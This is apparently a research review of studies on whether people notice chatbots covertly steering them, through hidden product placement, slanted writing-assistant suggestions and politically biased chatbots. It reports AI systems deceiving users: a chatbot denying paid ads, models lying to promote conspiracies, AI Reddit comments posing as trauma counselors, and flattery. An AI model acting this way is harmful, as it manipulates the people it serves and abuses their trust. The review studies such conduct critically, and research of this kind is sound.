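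Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, since steered shoppers stood by their choices as firmly as other shoppers and mostly continued to do so after learning they had been steered. But they may have stood by their choices because little was at stake. All five books in a set were the catalog's closest matches to the shopper's request, so a shopper whom the chatbot moved from one to another may have lost very little. In every version, more than 60% of participants preferred a dollar to the book, which suggests that few were strongly attached to any title. The experiment shows that people rarely regret being steered between similar cheap books, but they would have more to regret if a chatbot steered them into a payday loan.

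The drop was the same size in the labeled version as in the others, although those participants had already seen the promotion labeled. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these participants had not taken in the labels. Participants may also have been reacting to the explanation, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI.

Shoppers might detect promotion more or less often in ordinary shopping than in a single session with a free book. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which many people would do before an expensive purchase. Over weeks of use, a shopper might notice a pattern in the recommendations or might come to trust the chatbot more. The models were also told to persuade strongly, whereas the flight-booking tests involved mild suggestions. Inexperience with AI probably does not explain the low detection, because three-quarters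 of the participants used chatbots at least a few times a week.

### Advertisements in everyday tasks

People who ask a chatbot for a meal plan or a cover letter, unlike people in a bookshop, may not expect product recommendations, which could make promotion easier to spot. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation with 179 participants. The final version appeared in December 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*.

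Participants did three assigned writing or planning tasks and one of their own, then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes. Software identified the topic of each request, picked one of ten relevant products at random, and had the model work it subtly into the reply. When asked for a diet and exercise routine, for example, the chatbot promoted the app MyFitnessPal. It advertised products about eight times per conversation on average.

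The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both several generations old by late 2026. For each model, one group saw no advertisements, one saw unlabeled advertisements, and one saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, so modest differences between them could easily be due to chance.

About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link (51.7%) noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. Tang and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2024 version that the other half "did not notice any ads" despite the disclosure. This overstates the result, because the question was about the link, and most people in these groups did notice brands in the replies.

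GPT-4o users who saw unlabeled advertisements rated the chatbot as more helpful and more credible than those who saw none. The links, which some people mistook for references, may have raised these ratings. The product names may have helped too, because "log your meals in MyFitnessPal" sounds more specific than "keep track of what you eat".

An automated test gave the opposite result. GPT-4o graded a smaller model's answers on a standard set of tasks and scored the version with advertisements lower in every category. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the model were different, but they suggest that advertisements can make answers worse without users thinking less of the chatbot.

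GPT-3.5 advertised more clumsily than GPT-4o. Its users had the most negative view of the advertised products, and it often kept advertising after they asked it to stop, whereas GPT-4o tended to comply. Advertisements may get harder to notice as models improve. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the much newer models in the e-book experiment kept their promotion unobtrusive.

Participants complained most when an advertisement didn't fit the task. In one teacher's cover letter, the model wrote that the applicant had made classroom materials with Canva, a design tool, and the teacher marked the passage as inappropriate. Some participants thought their ability to spot advertising would depend on the situation, such as whether they had asked for recommendations or whether the product seemed out of place. This puts shoppers at a disadvantage, because a product name looks most natural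 in an answer to "what should I buy?"

Asking the chatbot didn't reliably help. One participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it answered no. The participant later complained that it had lied by saying something "technically true".

Two features of the study probably made the advertisements easier to notice than they would be today. The chatbot inserted a product into every reply even remotely related to one, while a commercial service could do so once a week. Also, 173 of the 179 participants had used ChatGPT, which carried no advertising at the time. One of them thought the promotion was obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". Users who are used to seeing products in chatbot conversations don't have that contrast to help them.

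### Brand names in search answers

*A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR* (Zelch, Hagen and Potthast, 2024) tested whether readers notice brands in AI-written answers to search queries. Its 175 participants read finished answers to questions such as how to lose weight or what to watch. GPT-4 and the search chatbot You Chat wrote the answers, and the researchers prompted an AI model to add brand names, often telling it to be subtle. Participants rated how informative and coherent each answer was and could leave a comment. The researchers told them about the advertisements only after these ratings, then asked them to rate the answers again.

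Before that point, 60 of the 175 participants (34%) had referred to advertising in their comments. This is a minimum, since others may have noticed it without mentioning it. The share is higher than the 22.3% in the e-book experiment even though nobody had asked about bias, perhaps because these participants were judging a text and read it more critically than a shopper would.

Some readers noticed a brand but not the advertisement. One person had wondered why an answer talked about Facebook. Another realized that an answer was promoting products only after the researchers pointed it out. Readers also disagreed about whether Maggi, a seasoning brand, belonged in a recipe. One thought the recipe needed it, while another considered it unnecessary and called it an obvious advertisement.

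Readers noticed the advertising when it was excessive. An answer about organizing a dinner party mentioned about ten brands, from Hallmark invitations to the planning app Trello, and several readers complained before anyone had told them about advertisements. An answer to "What to watch?" got favorable comments at the same stage. Once they knew to look for advertisements, all five of its readers listed Netflix, but only three listed Samsung and three listed Disney+. So even people searching a short text for advertisements can miss some.

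Learning about the advertisements barely changed the ratings. Ratings of GPT-4's answers to general questions fell from 5.0 to 4.9 out of 6 for informativeness and from 5.2 to 5.1 for coherence. The change may have been small partly because people wanted to be consistent, as they rated the same text twice within minutes.

These figures all come from answers that contained advertising, so they don't measure how often readers would suspect an answer without any. A small check by some of the same researchers, in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea. Three people looked for advertising in 100 examples that GPT-4 had misjudged. GPT-4 had missed an inserted advertisement in half of them and reported one in the other half, where none had been inserted. By majority vote, the three people caught 47 of the 50 inserted advertisements,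 but they also saw advertising in 26 of the 50 examples where none had been inserted.

That 52% false-alarm rate is probably far above the rate for ordinary answers, since the researchers deliberately picked texts that had already fooled a model. But ordinary answers can cause the same errors for the same reason. Search chatbots draw on company websites and sometimes repeat their enthusiastic language, so an answer can sound like an advertisement even when nobody paid for it. A reader who treats a promotional tone as proof of payment will often be wrong, and will also miss the plainly worded caveats that worked so well in the e-book shop.

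A newer study, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested which ad placements users prefer. It put the same advertisement at four different points in or around an answer and had people compare the versions in pairs, collecting more than 18,000 judgments across 258 conversations. The judges knew that each answer contained an advertisement, so the study doesn't measure whether people notice one unprompted and can't confirm or overturn the earlier results.

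Overall, people tended to like placements less when they made the advertisement easier to notice. When the advertisement carried a label, their preference shifted towards placing it at the end of the answer. Ai and colleagues also trained a small model on these judgments, and it predicted people's preferences better than eight leading models without that training. A company could use a similar model to place advertisements where users mind them least, which might mean fewer users notice them, even if nobody intended to hide them.

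## Whether people notice a chatbot pushing a viewpoint

Users have fewer clues when a chatbot pushes a viewpoint than when it promotes a product, because there is no product name to look for. An answer about school testing or the death penalty can favor one side through its choice of arguments without revealing who benefits. Some of the best evidence comes from writing assistants, which suggest ways to finish people's sentences in email programs and word processors.

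Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people in the United States write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI suggestions. The rest saw suggested text from GPT-3 in gray when they stopped typing for about a second and a half, and could accept it word by word with the tab key. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. Neither version was designed to benefit anyone, although a company that owns a social network would have an obvious use for the version that argued for social media.

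People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side, and their own opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The average shift in opinion was about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, less than half the shift in the posts.

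Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely, but those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences, still wrote posts that favored its viewpoint.

Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the side Jakesch and colleagues had chosen, and that only 8% were balanced. After participants had used the assistant, the researchers asked them whether its suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said no. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said no and more than half said yes.

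These figures only approximate detection rates. A participant who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible might have answered yes, and one who found them balanced but silly might have answered no. Participants didn't have to say which side the assistant favored. There was also no comparison group, so we don't know how many people would have called a neutral assistant unbalanced. Still, the slant was strong, appearing in six out of seven sentences, and most people who saw it didn't object.

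The format probably helped hide the slant. Participants saw only a sentence or two at a time, each continuing what they had just typed, so a one-sided suggestion could pass for help with the point they were making. Suggestions that completed a half-written sentence were also less one-sided, with 62% supporting the chosen side.

### A warning that made no difference

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the researchers from the 2023 study then tested whether telling people about the slant would help. Their paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

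In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, all in favor of testing. The third read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. The survey that followed mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to make participants less likely to guess the study's purpose.

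People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect, so something about writing alongside the assistant added to the shift. Conversation also seems to make AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an experiment on British political issues, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a fixed message written by AI.

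About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. The size of their shift is hard to compare with that of the others because they chose to reject the suggestions. Still, a user can honestly report having ignored the assistant even though their opinion moved towards its position.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so that it could track how each person's views changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4 gave liberal suggestions on some topics and conservative ones on others. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

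According to Dolan, most people who saw the slanted suggestions considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. "Manipulation" fits this experiment because the researchers chose the slant, but a commercial assistant might lean the same way without anyone planning it.

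Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected people who knew about the bias to resist it.

The researchers chose at random whom to warn, so this is a fair test of whether knowing about a slant helps. Participants who read and believed the warning did not have to detect that a bias existed. On average, the warned participants' views shifted as much as everyone else's.

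Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to separate several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, or infer their opinion from it. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. In the first two cases, a warning about the assistant does little good because the writer is responding to their own essay.

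*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people handle AI suggestions moment by moment, found that writers with an assistant stopped searching their memory for ideas and instead judged and developed the ones on the screen. This may be another reason people miss a slant, since someone judging the quality of a suggested sentence has little reason to ask why the assistant never suggests the opposite view.

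Other kinds of warning may work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) both found that giving people information beforehand made a chatbot less persuasive in conversation. Williams-Ceci wonders whether writers need to see the warning next to each suggestion as they read it.

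### Chatbots with a political slant

People can question a chatbot, which should give them more chances to notice a slant. In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the people who used a liberal or conservative chatbot called it biased. That is well above the figures for writing assistants, but it is hard to interpret because the false-alarm rate (the share of people who call an unbiased chatbot biased) is missing.

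The study's 299 participants, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, did two tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The first task concerned topics that few people know much about, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Four out of five conversations opened with a version of "What is it?" The chatbot's account was the first that many of these users had seen, so they had no earlier one to compare it with. Opinions generally moved towards the chatbot's side, except where people's views were already close to it.

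In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed the chatbot's feedback with it and then decided. Democrats who used a conservative chatbot took an average of 5.7 percentage points from education and 2.7 from welfare, and gave 5.5 to veterans and 3.0 to public safety. Republicans who used a liberal chatbot added 5.0 points to education and 3.4 to welfare, taking most of it from public safety.

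The people who called their chatbot biased shifted their opinions about as much as those who didn't. This is consistent with the warning's failure, but it is weaker evidence. Fewer than 200 people used a slanted chatbot, and they were divided by party and by the direction of the slant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge.

They also used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, such as appeals to values or to authority, and found no significant difference between the slanted chatbots and the neutral one. The slanted chatbots differed in subject matter. The conservative one talked more about safety and about veterans who had sacrificed for their country, and the liberal one talked more about fairness and the most vulnerable residents. A user watching for persuasion techniques would have found about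 as many in the neutral chatbot. To notice the slant, the user had to think of considerations the chatbot left out, much as a shopper in the e-book experiment had to wonder why one book got a single line.

The researchers suggest educating people about AI because participants who said they knew more about it than most people were less influenced on some measures. The evidence is thin, since the clearest result appeared only among Democrats on one type of topic, and participants rated their own knowledge of AI.

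Users also cannot rely on a feeling that the conversation went badly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Belief moved substantially in both directions. People the chatbot pushed towards the conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative than the other group did, and reported greater trust in AI.

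A later correction did reverse the effect on these people, and the chatbot became much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to give only accurate information. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But requiring accuracy would protect people less against a slant like the one in the budget task, which came mostly from what the chatbot emphasized.

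A chatbot can also be pleasant while arguing against the user's view. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 616 people in Britain, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In two of the groups, they told the model to hold one of these positions where it was tenable, but did not tell it to persuade. Opinions moved towards the assigned position in both groups, and moved further when that position was "not far enough".

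The researchers found flattery or avoidance of real challenge in nearly all the conversations. This behavior was not associated with how far people's opinions moved, but it affected how they experienced the conversation. Users' satisfaction may therefore depend on how agreeable the chatbot is and be a poor measure of its influence on their opinions.

Opinions also moved in a feminist direction when Frantzi and colleagues gave the model no position. By contrast, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were persuasive when explicitly instructed to argue a side, but that their natural slant had no detectable effect. The studies differ in their topics and in whether people spoke or typed, so it remains unclear how much an uninstructed slant matters. Steering on somebody's behalf is closer to the instructed case, since an owner or a campaign can tell the model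 what result it wants.

### Whether people miss a slant they agree with

The gap between 10% and 30% in the 2023 writing experiment suggests that people notice a slant less when they share it. That seems plausible, but part of the 30% may just be disagreement. The question asked about "balanced and reasonable" together, and a person who disagrees with a suggestion is more likely to find it unreasonable.

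The other weakness is how Jakesch and colleagues determined who agreed with the assistant. To avoid committing participants to a position before they wrote, they asked them at the end what they had thought beforehand. Someone the assistant had won over might have misremembered holding its view all along, and would then have been counted as agreeing from the start. If such people also tended not to suspect the assistant, they would make the gap look larger than it was.

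*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* seems at first to contradict the pattern, because its participants judged the chatbot's stance less accurately when it disagreed with them. The chatbot spoke openly as a Democrat or a Republican. Overall, 73.4% of participants correctly reported whether it had agreed or disagreed, but accuracy ranged from 96.5% in the easiest of the four combinations to 53.6% in the hardest, which is only slightly above chance.

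The two results can both be right. If people assume a polite chatbot agrees with them unless it very clearly disagrees, they will be correct almost every time it agrees and often wrong when it disagrees, without being any better at perceiving agreement. In signal detection theory, this reflects their criterion more than their sensitivity. People who take agreement for granted may also not consider it a slant, even when they can report it correctly.

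A slant that matches the user's views usually has less room to change them, though. In Fisher and colleagues' first task, the conservative chatbot didn't significantly increase Republicans' support for conservative policies, probably because they already supported them. The budget results show the largest changes among people whose chatbot opposed their politics, although the researchers claim the reverse in their discussion. A slant the user agrees with might still harden an opinion, or persuade a loyal partisan on a detail they had never considered.

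*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, as the most prominent example of a chatbot with built-in politics, because its maker set it up to be "not woke". The paper cites preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity to check claims. Grok's general leaning is public knowledge, but knowing it doesn't tell a user whether a particular answer is slanted, and users who share Grok's politics may be the least likely to wonder.

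In experiments, He and colleagues gave 705 people left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots for checking news headlines. Participants saw examples of the news outlets each chatbot used, and colored badges marked the politics of every source it cited. With these cues, most people correctly identified which way the chatbots leaned. Their trust in the headlines still followed the chatbots' verdicts, even when the chatbot's politics opposed their own. Trust also moved when the verdict was wrong or inconclusive, which is less sensible than accepting a correct verdict from a biased source.

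### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers chose the topic in all of these experiments, most of which lasted only minutes. Outside a laboratory, people talk to chatbots about whatever they like, and most of these conversations are unrelated to politics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

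Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Because the groups were assigned at random, the small difference between them includes the chatbot's influence on users in the first group who grew suspicious and on those who didn't. Undetected steering therefore had very little effect on average, unless many users noticed the steering and moved the opposite way in protest.

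The average doesn't show how strongly the chatbot influenced the people who discussed the policy with it. If only one user in ten raised the topic (an invented number), an effect of 0.34 standard deviations on those users, nearly as large as that of the open conversation, would average out to the 0.034 that the experiment found. The small average could therefore mean that covert argument is weak, or that it is fairly strong but the chatbot rarely had a chance to use it.

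If covert argument is weak in itself, users are reasonably safe from it everywhere, but if it had little effect mostly because the subject rarely came up, they are safe only from a chatbot that waits for one particular subject. In the bookshop run by Salvi and colleagues, every conversation was about the goods for sale, and the concealed version of the chatbot still changed about one choice in seven. In the weeks before a referendum, far more people would presumably ask a chatbot about the question on the ballot. A chatbot's owner could also slant its answers on fifty subjects instead of one.

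Some evidence suggests that covert steering is weaker as well as rarer. The e-book chatbot lost about 20 points of influence when it had to avoid suspicion. A chatbot that argues openly can keep adding evidence and returning to its point, which one posing as neutral can't do much without revealing its aim. People in the open conversation could see that the chatbot was trying to change their minds, yet they moved the most. An owner who wants influence may therefore gain more from arguments that users recognize as arguments, provided that users are willing to sit through them.

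Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla doubt that many people would end up in conversations with a chatbot that pushes a viewpoint. They argue that chatbots can't force people into these conversations, so experiments that assign people to them probably overstate the danger to democracy. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also expects that it will be hard to turn persuasive ability into real-world influence.

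Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though frontier models out-argue champion debaters within them. This is a fair point about open persuasion, because somebody would probably have noticed a successful campaign. It is weaker for steering that users don't notice, since they wouldn't report it. A randomized field experiment is useful here because it can detect influence that nobody has complained about. One such experiment, on one policy, is limited evidence, but it should lower the estimate of how much a general-purpose chatbot could achieve this way.

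How long any shift lasts is also unclear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of an open conversation remained a month later. The writing experiments measured opinions only shortly after people finished writing.

### Missing the machine and missing its aim

Chatbot users know that a machine is writing the replies but may not know what its owner wants the replies to achieve. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so they expect replies that aim to persuade. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling users that a machine had written them. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

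The researchers used AI to guess users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts, and tailored some of the replies to match. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a trauma counselor. The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

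The archive contains only the AI's comments, so it can't show how many readers suspected that a machine wrote them. But readers had little evidence to judge by. The 1,532 comments appeared in 1,515 threads, so nearly every thread contained only one of them, a confident reply from somebody who seemed to have relevant experience.

The pattern in the AI's comments is visible only to someone who reads them together, as Jaidka and Ahmed did. Three-quarters of the comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or research reports, and 93% contained some disagreement or correction. The AI relied more on citations and less on personal experience than human commenters on the forum did, and it was more combative. A user of a slanted chatbot is in much the same position as a reader of one thread, because they see only their own conversation and the evidence of a slant is spread across thousands of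 other people's.

Knowing they were talking to a machine may not have made people harder to persuade. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's position.

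The people who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, which is one way people defend their own views, and were more persuaded. Many of them thought an AI's position was fixed, or doubted that it could hold a real opinion, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

The finding may not apply to Reddit. The experiments used a low-stakes question, when to exercise, and the AI didn't need a false biography to argue its side. A reader who learned that the trauma counselor was a language model would have had good reason to discount the whole comment. But someone using a slanted chatbot already knows it is an AI, and if Tomaino is right, that may be partly why they don't challenge its arguments.

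## How people recognise a persuasion attempt, and why chatbot replies escape it

Most adults have learned that salespeople flatter and advertisements exaggerate, and the people who missed the steering in these experiments probably knew this too. But research on human salespeople and liars has found that people use this knowledge only under certain conditions, and a conversation with a chatbot meets few of those conditions.

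### What people know about persuasion

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuasion and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them, which doesn't have to mean resisting. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, credit the idea with inspiring much research in consumer psychology, advertising and many other fields.

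The model distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people bring to a persuasion attempt (Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis, *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*). Topic knowledge is about the product or issue. In the calorie example, it would include knowing that a free app does the same job. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, including who they are and what they want. Persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about marketers' goals and tactics, how those tactics affect people psychologically, and how effective and appropriate they are, according to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on the model. People can also use this knowledge to persuade others, such as when they talk a friend into seeing a film.

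Topic knowledge can protect a user who suspects nothing. Someone who already uses the free app will ignore the recommendation without wondering who paid for it. Users often ask a chatbot because they lack topic knowledge, and they then have to rely on the other two kinds.

Friestad and Wright also describe a "change of meaning" that happens when someone recognises a persuasion attempt. A customer hears "that color suits you" as a compliment until it occurs to them that the clerk may say this to everyone. The customer then hears the same words as a tactic, and typically steps back from the conversation to think about what the clerk wants. In the calorie example, "the easiest way to stay consistent" sounds like a helpful tip unless the user knows about the payment, in which case it sounds like a sales line.

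A change of meaning can come after a person has already made a choice. In the e-book experiment, some people gave up their book only after the researchers explained the promotion, perhaps because they then saw the chatbot's enthusiasm as a tactic for the first time.

### Why people don't always use what they know

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, tested when customers become suspicious of a salesperson. They argued that suspicion depends on how readily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity the customer has to spare.

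Campbell and Kirmani's experiments varied how obvious the salesperson's motive was and how much mental capacity participants had to spare, as Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes. The salesperson flattered the customer either before the purchase, when the motive is obvious, or after it, when the salesperson has less to gain. Some participants were the targets of the flattery, and others only observed it. Targets have less capacity to spare because they have to keep up their side of the conversation.

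When the salesperson's motive was obvious, targets and observers both became suspicious. When it was less obvious, busy targets were less likely to suspect anything and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. Campbell and Kirmani explain this as a two-stage process. People form a first impression automatically ("this person is nice"), but correcting it ("this person wants a commission") takes some effort, so a busy person may never do it.

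Reminding people of persuasion motives in a setting unrelated to sales made busy targets more suspicious. Turning people's thoughts to something else could make even observers with mental capacity to spare less suspicious. Knowledge of motives triggered suspicion, but general knowledge of tactics did not. So a user who knows that flattery can be a sales technique may still accept a chatbot's compliment because it doesn't occur to them that somebody profits from it. However, these experiments measured how people judged the salesperson, and a customer who doubts a clerk's sincerity may still buy from them.

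A seller's role alone can make people suspicious. Main, Dahl and Darke ran three experiments with 102 people at a sunglasses kiosk, according to a Florida State University news release (2007). Darke told Insurance Journal (2007) that participants distrusted the clerk's compliments "even when it was obvious the compliment didn't serve any underlying sales motive". This is compatible with Campbell and Kirmani's result, because their busy targets were less suspicious than the observers but could still have had some doubts.

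In signal detection terms, distrusting a compliment with no ulterior motive is a false alarm. Customers seem to have a low threshold for suspecting clerks, so they are quick to spot a sales pitch but also unfair to sincere clerks.

Some people are more watchful than others, but this helps only when there is something to notice. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on possible gains. The loss-focused group generally used their persuasion knowledge more readily, but the two groups rated brands alike when a message made the intent to manipulate very obvious or gave no sign of it. Priming the gain-focused group to be suspicious made them react much like the loss-focused group. Both groups would presumably fail to recognise persuasion in a chatbot reply that showed no sign of a motive.

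### Why people assume honesty

Customers at a sunglasses kiosk at least know that they are dealing with a seller. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe others until something triggers suspicion, and that before then they usually don't even consider that they might be deceived. He once put this down to lazy or flawed thinking but now considers it useful, because communication depends on trust and most people are honest most of the time.

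A trigger can be a known motive to lie, a suspicious manner, a statement the listener knows to be false, or a warning from someone else. Without one, the listener continues to believe the speaker.

People are bad at detecting lies even when they are looking for them. In *When to believe lies*, Levine reports that participants across hundreds of studies averaged 54% accuracy when judging messages as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. With a neutral threshold, that is a d′ of about 0.2. Participants also believed messages more often than they doubted them, even though the researchers had told them that some might be false, so they recognized honest messages more reliably than lies.

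People are probably much less likely to detect steering when nobody has mentioned it. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary based on the theory, proposes that when nobody has raised the subject of deception, people's accuracy at spotting lies as they hear them approaches zero. If the same holds for steering, people detect it even less often at home, where no questionnaire follows the conversation, than the low rates in chatbot experiments suggest.

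Trying harder to read the speaker is not much help in detecting deception. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, notes that people overestimate their ability to detect lies. He also doubts that cues such as a person's manner reveal whether a particular statement is true. His theory favors comparing what someone says with what is known about the situation. For a chatbot user, that would mean looking less at the tone of a recommendation and more at what the recommended app costs and who sells it.

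The theory may not fully apply to chatbots, because it concerns lies between people, while a steered reply can consist entirely of true statements, as the replies in the e-book experiment mostly did. Many users also know that chatbots make mistakes and don't fully trust them. But a user who checks a reply for errors can confirm every fact without asking why the chatbot chose those facts.

### What a chatbot conversation lacks

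In a shop, the customer deals face to face with the person who benefits from a sale, or with an employee who represents them. In the calorie example, the user deals only with the chatbot and never meets the app's maker. Even a user who knows that OpenAI makes ChatGPT doesn't know which other companies have an interest in a particular answer. The user therefore lacks the agent knowledge that would bring a motive to mind. Intent disclosures can supply this agent knowledge, and they do raise persuasion knowledge.

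Most people who used the persuading chatbot in the e-book experiment reported no bias, although a shop's own chatbot should arouse more suspicion because it is more obvious who benefits. This may be because customers expect a bookshop to want to sell them a book but have no reason to think it prefers one of five similar titles.

The user has also asked for the advice. People naturally wonder why a stranger would recommend an app unprompted. A user who has just asked a chatbot for help tracking calories can explain the recommendation as an answer to their question, so the promotion looks like the help they wanted.

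On a page with conventional advertising, a border or a change of typeface shows where the advertisement begins. A recommendation inside a chatbot's answer has the same typeface, tone and grammar as the rest, and may share a sentence with useful advice. Researchers have modelled how readers recognise disguised advertising in news and search, but those readers can usually examine a separate item, while a chatbot user may have to become suspicious of part of a sentence.

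Finally, the user is busy describing the problem, reading a long answer and deciding what to ask next, all while thinking about their diet. This makes them more like Campbell and Kirmani's targets than their observers. The comparison isn't perfect, because a chatbot user can take as long as they like and reread the conversation, while a customer facing a clerk can't. But extra time alone may not help much, since even people who took their time in the 2023 writing experiment leaned towards the assistant's view.

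These conditions reinforce each other. A user who doesn't already suspect a motive needs spare attention to think of one, and the task takes up much of that attention. The evidence comes from older experiments on human salespeople and liars, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. Those experiments also don't show how much each condition contributes.

### Which cues people flag

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied the cues directly by interviewing 34 people over Zoom about eleven short conversations, each with two possible chatbot replies. One reply contained a "dark pattern", their term for a manipulative or deceptive way of interacting with the user. The other answered the same request without it. Participants didn't know that every pair contained a manipulative reply, but for each pair the interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative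 or deceptive.

On average, people recognized about 7.5 of the eleven patterns, and individual scores ranged from 2 to 11. The patterns differed greatly in how many people noticed them:

| What the manipulative reply did | People who recognized it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Listed products in an answer about bedroom lighting | 31 |
| Turned a role-play with a 14-year-old sexually explicit | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed mental health counselor | 29 |
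| Explained a simple coding bug at great length | 19 |
| Flattered the user about their intelligence | 17 |
| Drew on a paywalled article without disclosing its source | 15 |

The paper also gives an overall recognition rate of 82.9%. That would mean about nine patterns per person, which doesn't fit the average of 7.5. The 82.9% may include people who recognized a pattern only after the interviewer had defined it for them.

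Not all eleven patterns are self-interested steering. The product list comes closest. In that example, a user who had installed smart lights asked which color would help them fall asleep. The manipulative reply answered, then recommended several night lights, including one for $129.99. Nearly everyone objected, probably because the user already had lights and hadn't asked what to buy. In the e-book experiment, where people had asked for recommendations, far fewer reported bias. The two studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly, but the contrast fits the idea that promotion is harder to notice when people have asked for recommendations.

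People also flagged fake credentials, intrusive personal questions, one-sided political claims and anything that wasted their time. These cues either break a social rule or get in the user's way, and a company trying to steer people quietly could avoid most of them. One participant said of a politically slanted answer that somebody on the other side would "be happy and believe it and tell people".

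Flattery and long-windedness often went unnoticed because they resemble what chatbots normally do. Participants took compliments for politeness and length for thoroughness. Some focused on whether the reply had answered the question, and if it had, "everything was fine". Others trusted the chatbot more than themselves. One participant, who rated their own knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5, said they would believe a chatbot that placed them in the top 1–2% for intelligence, even without specific evidence. Across all participants, though, self-rated knowledge of AI was not consistently related to how well they recognised persuasion attempts.

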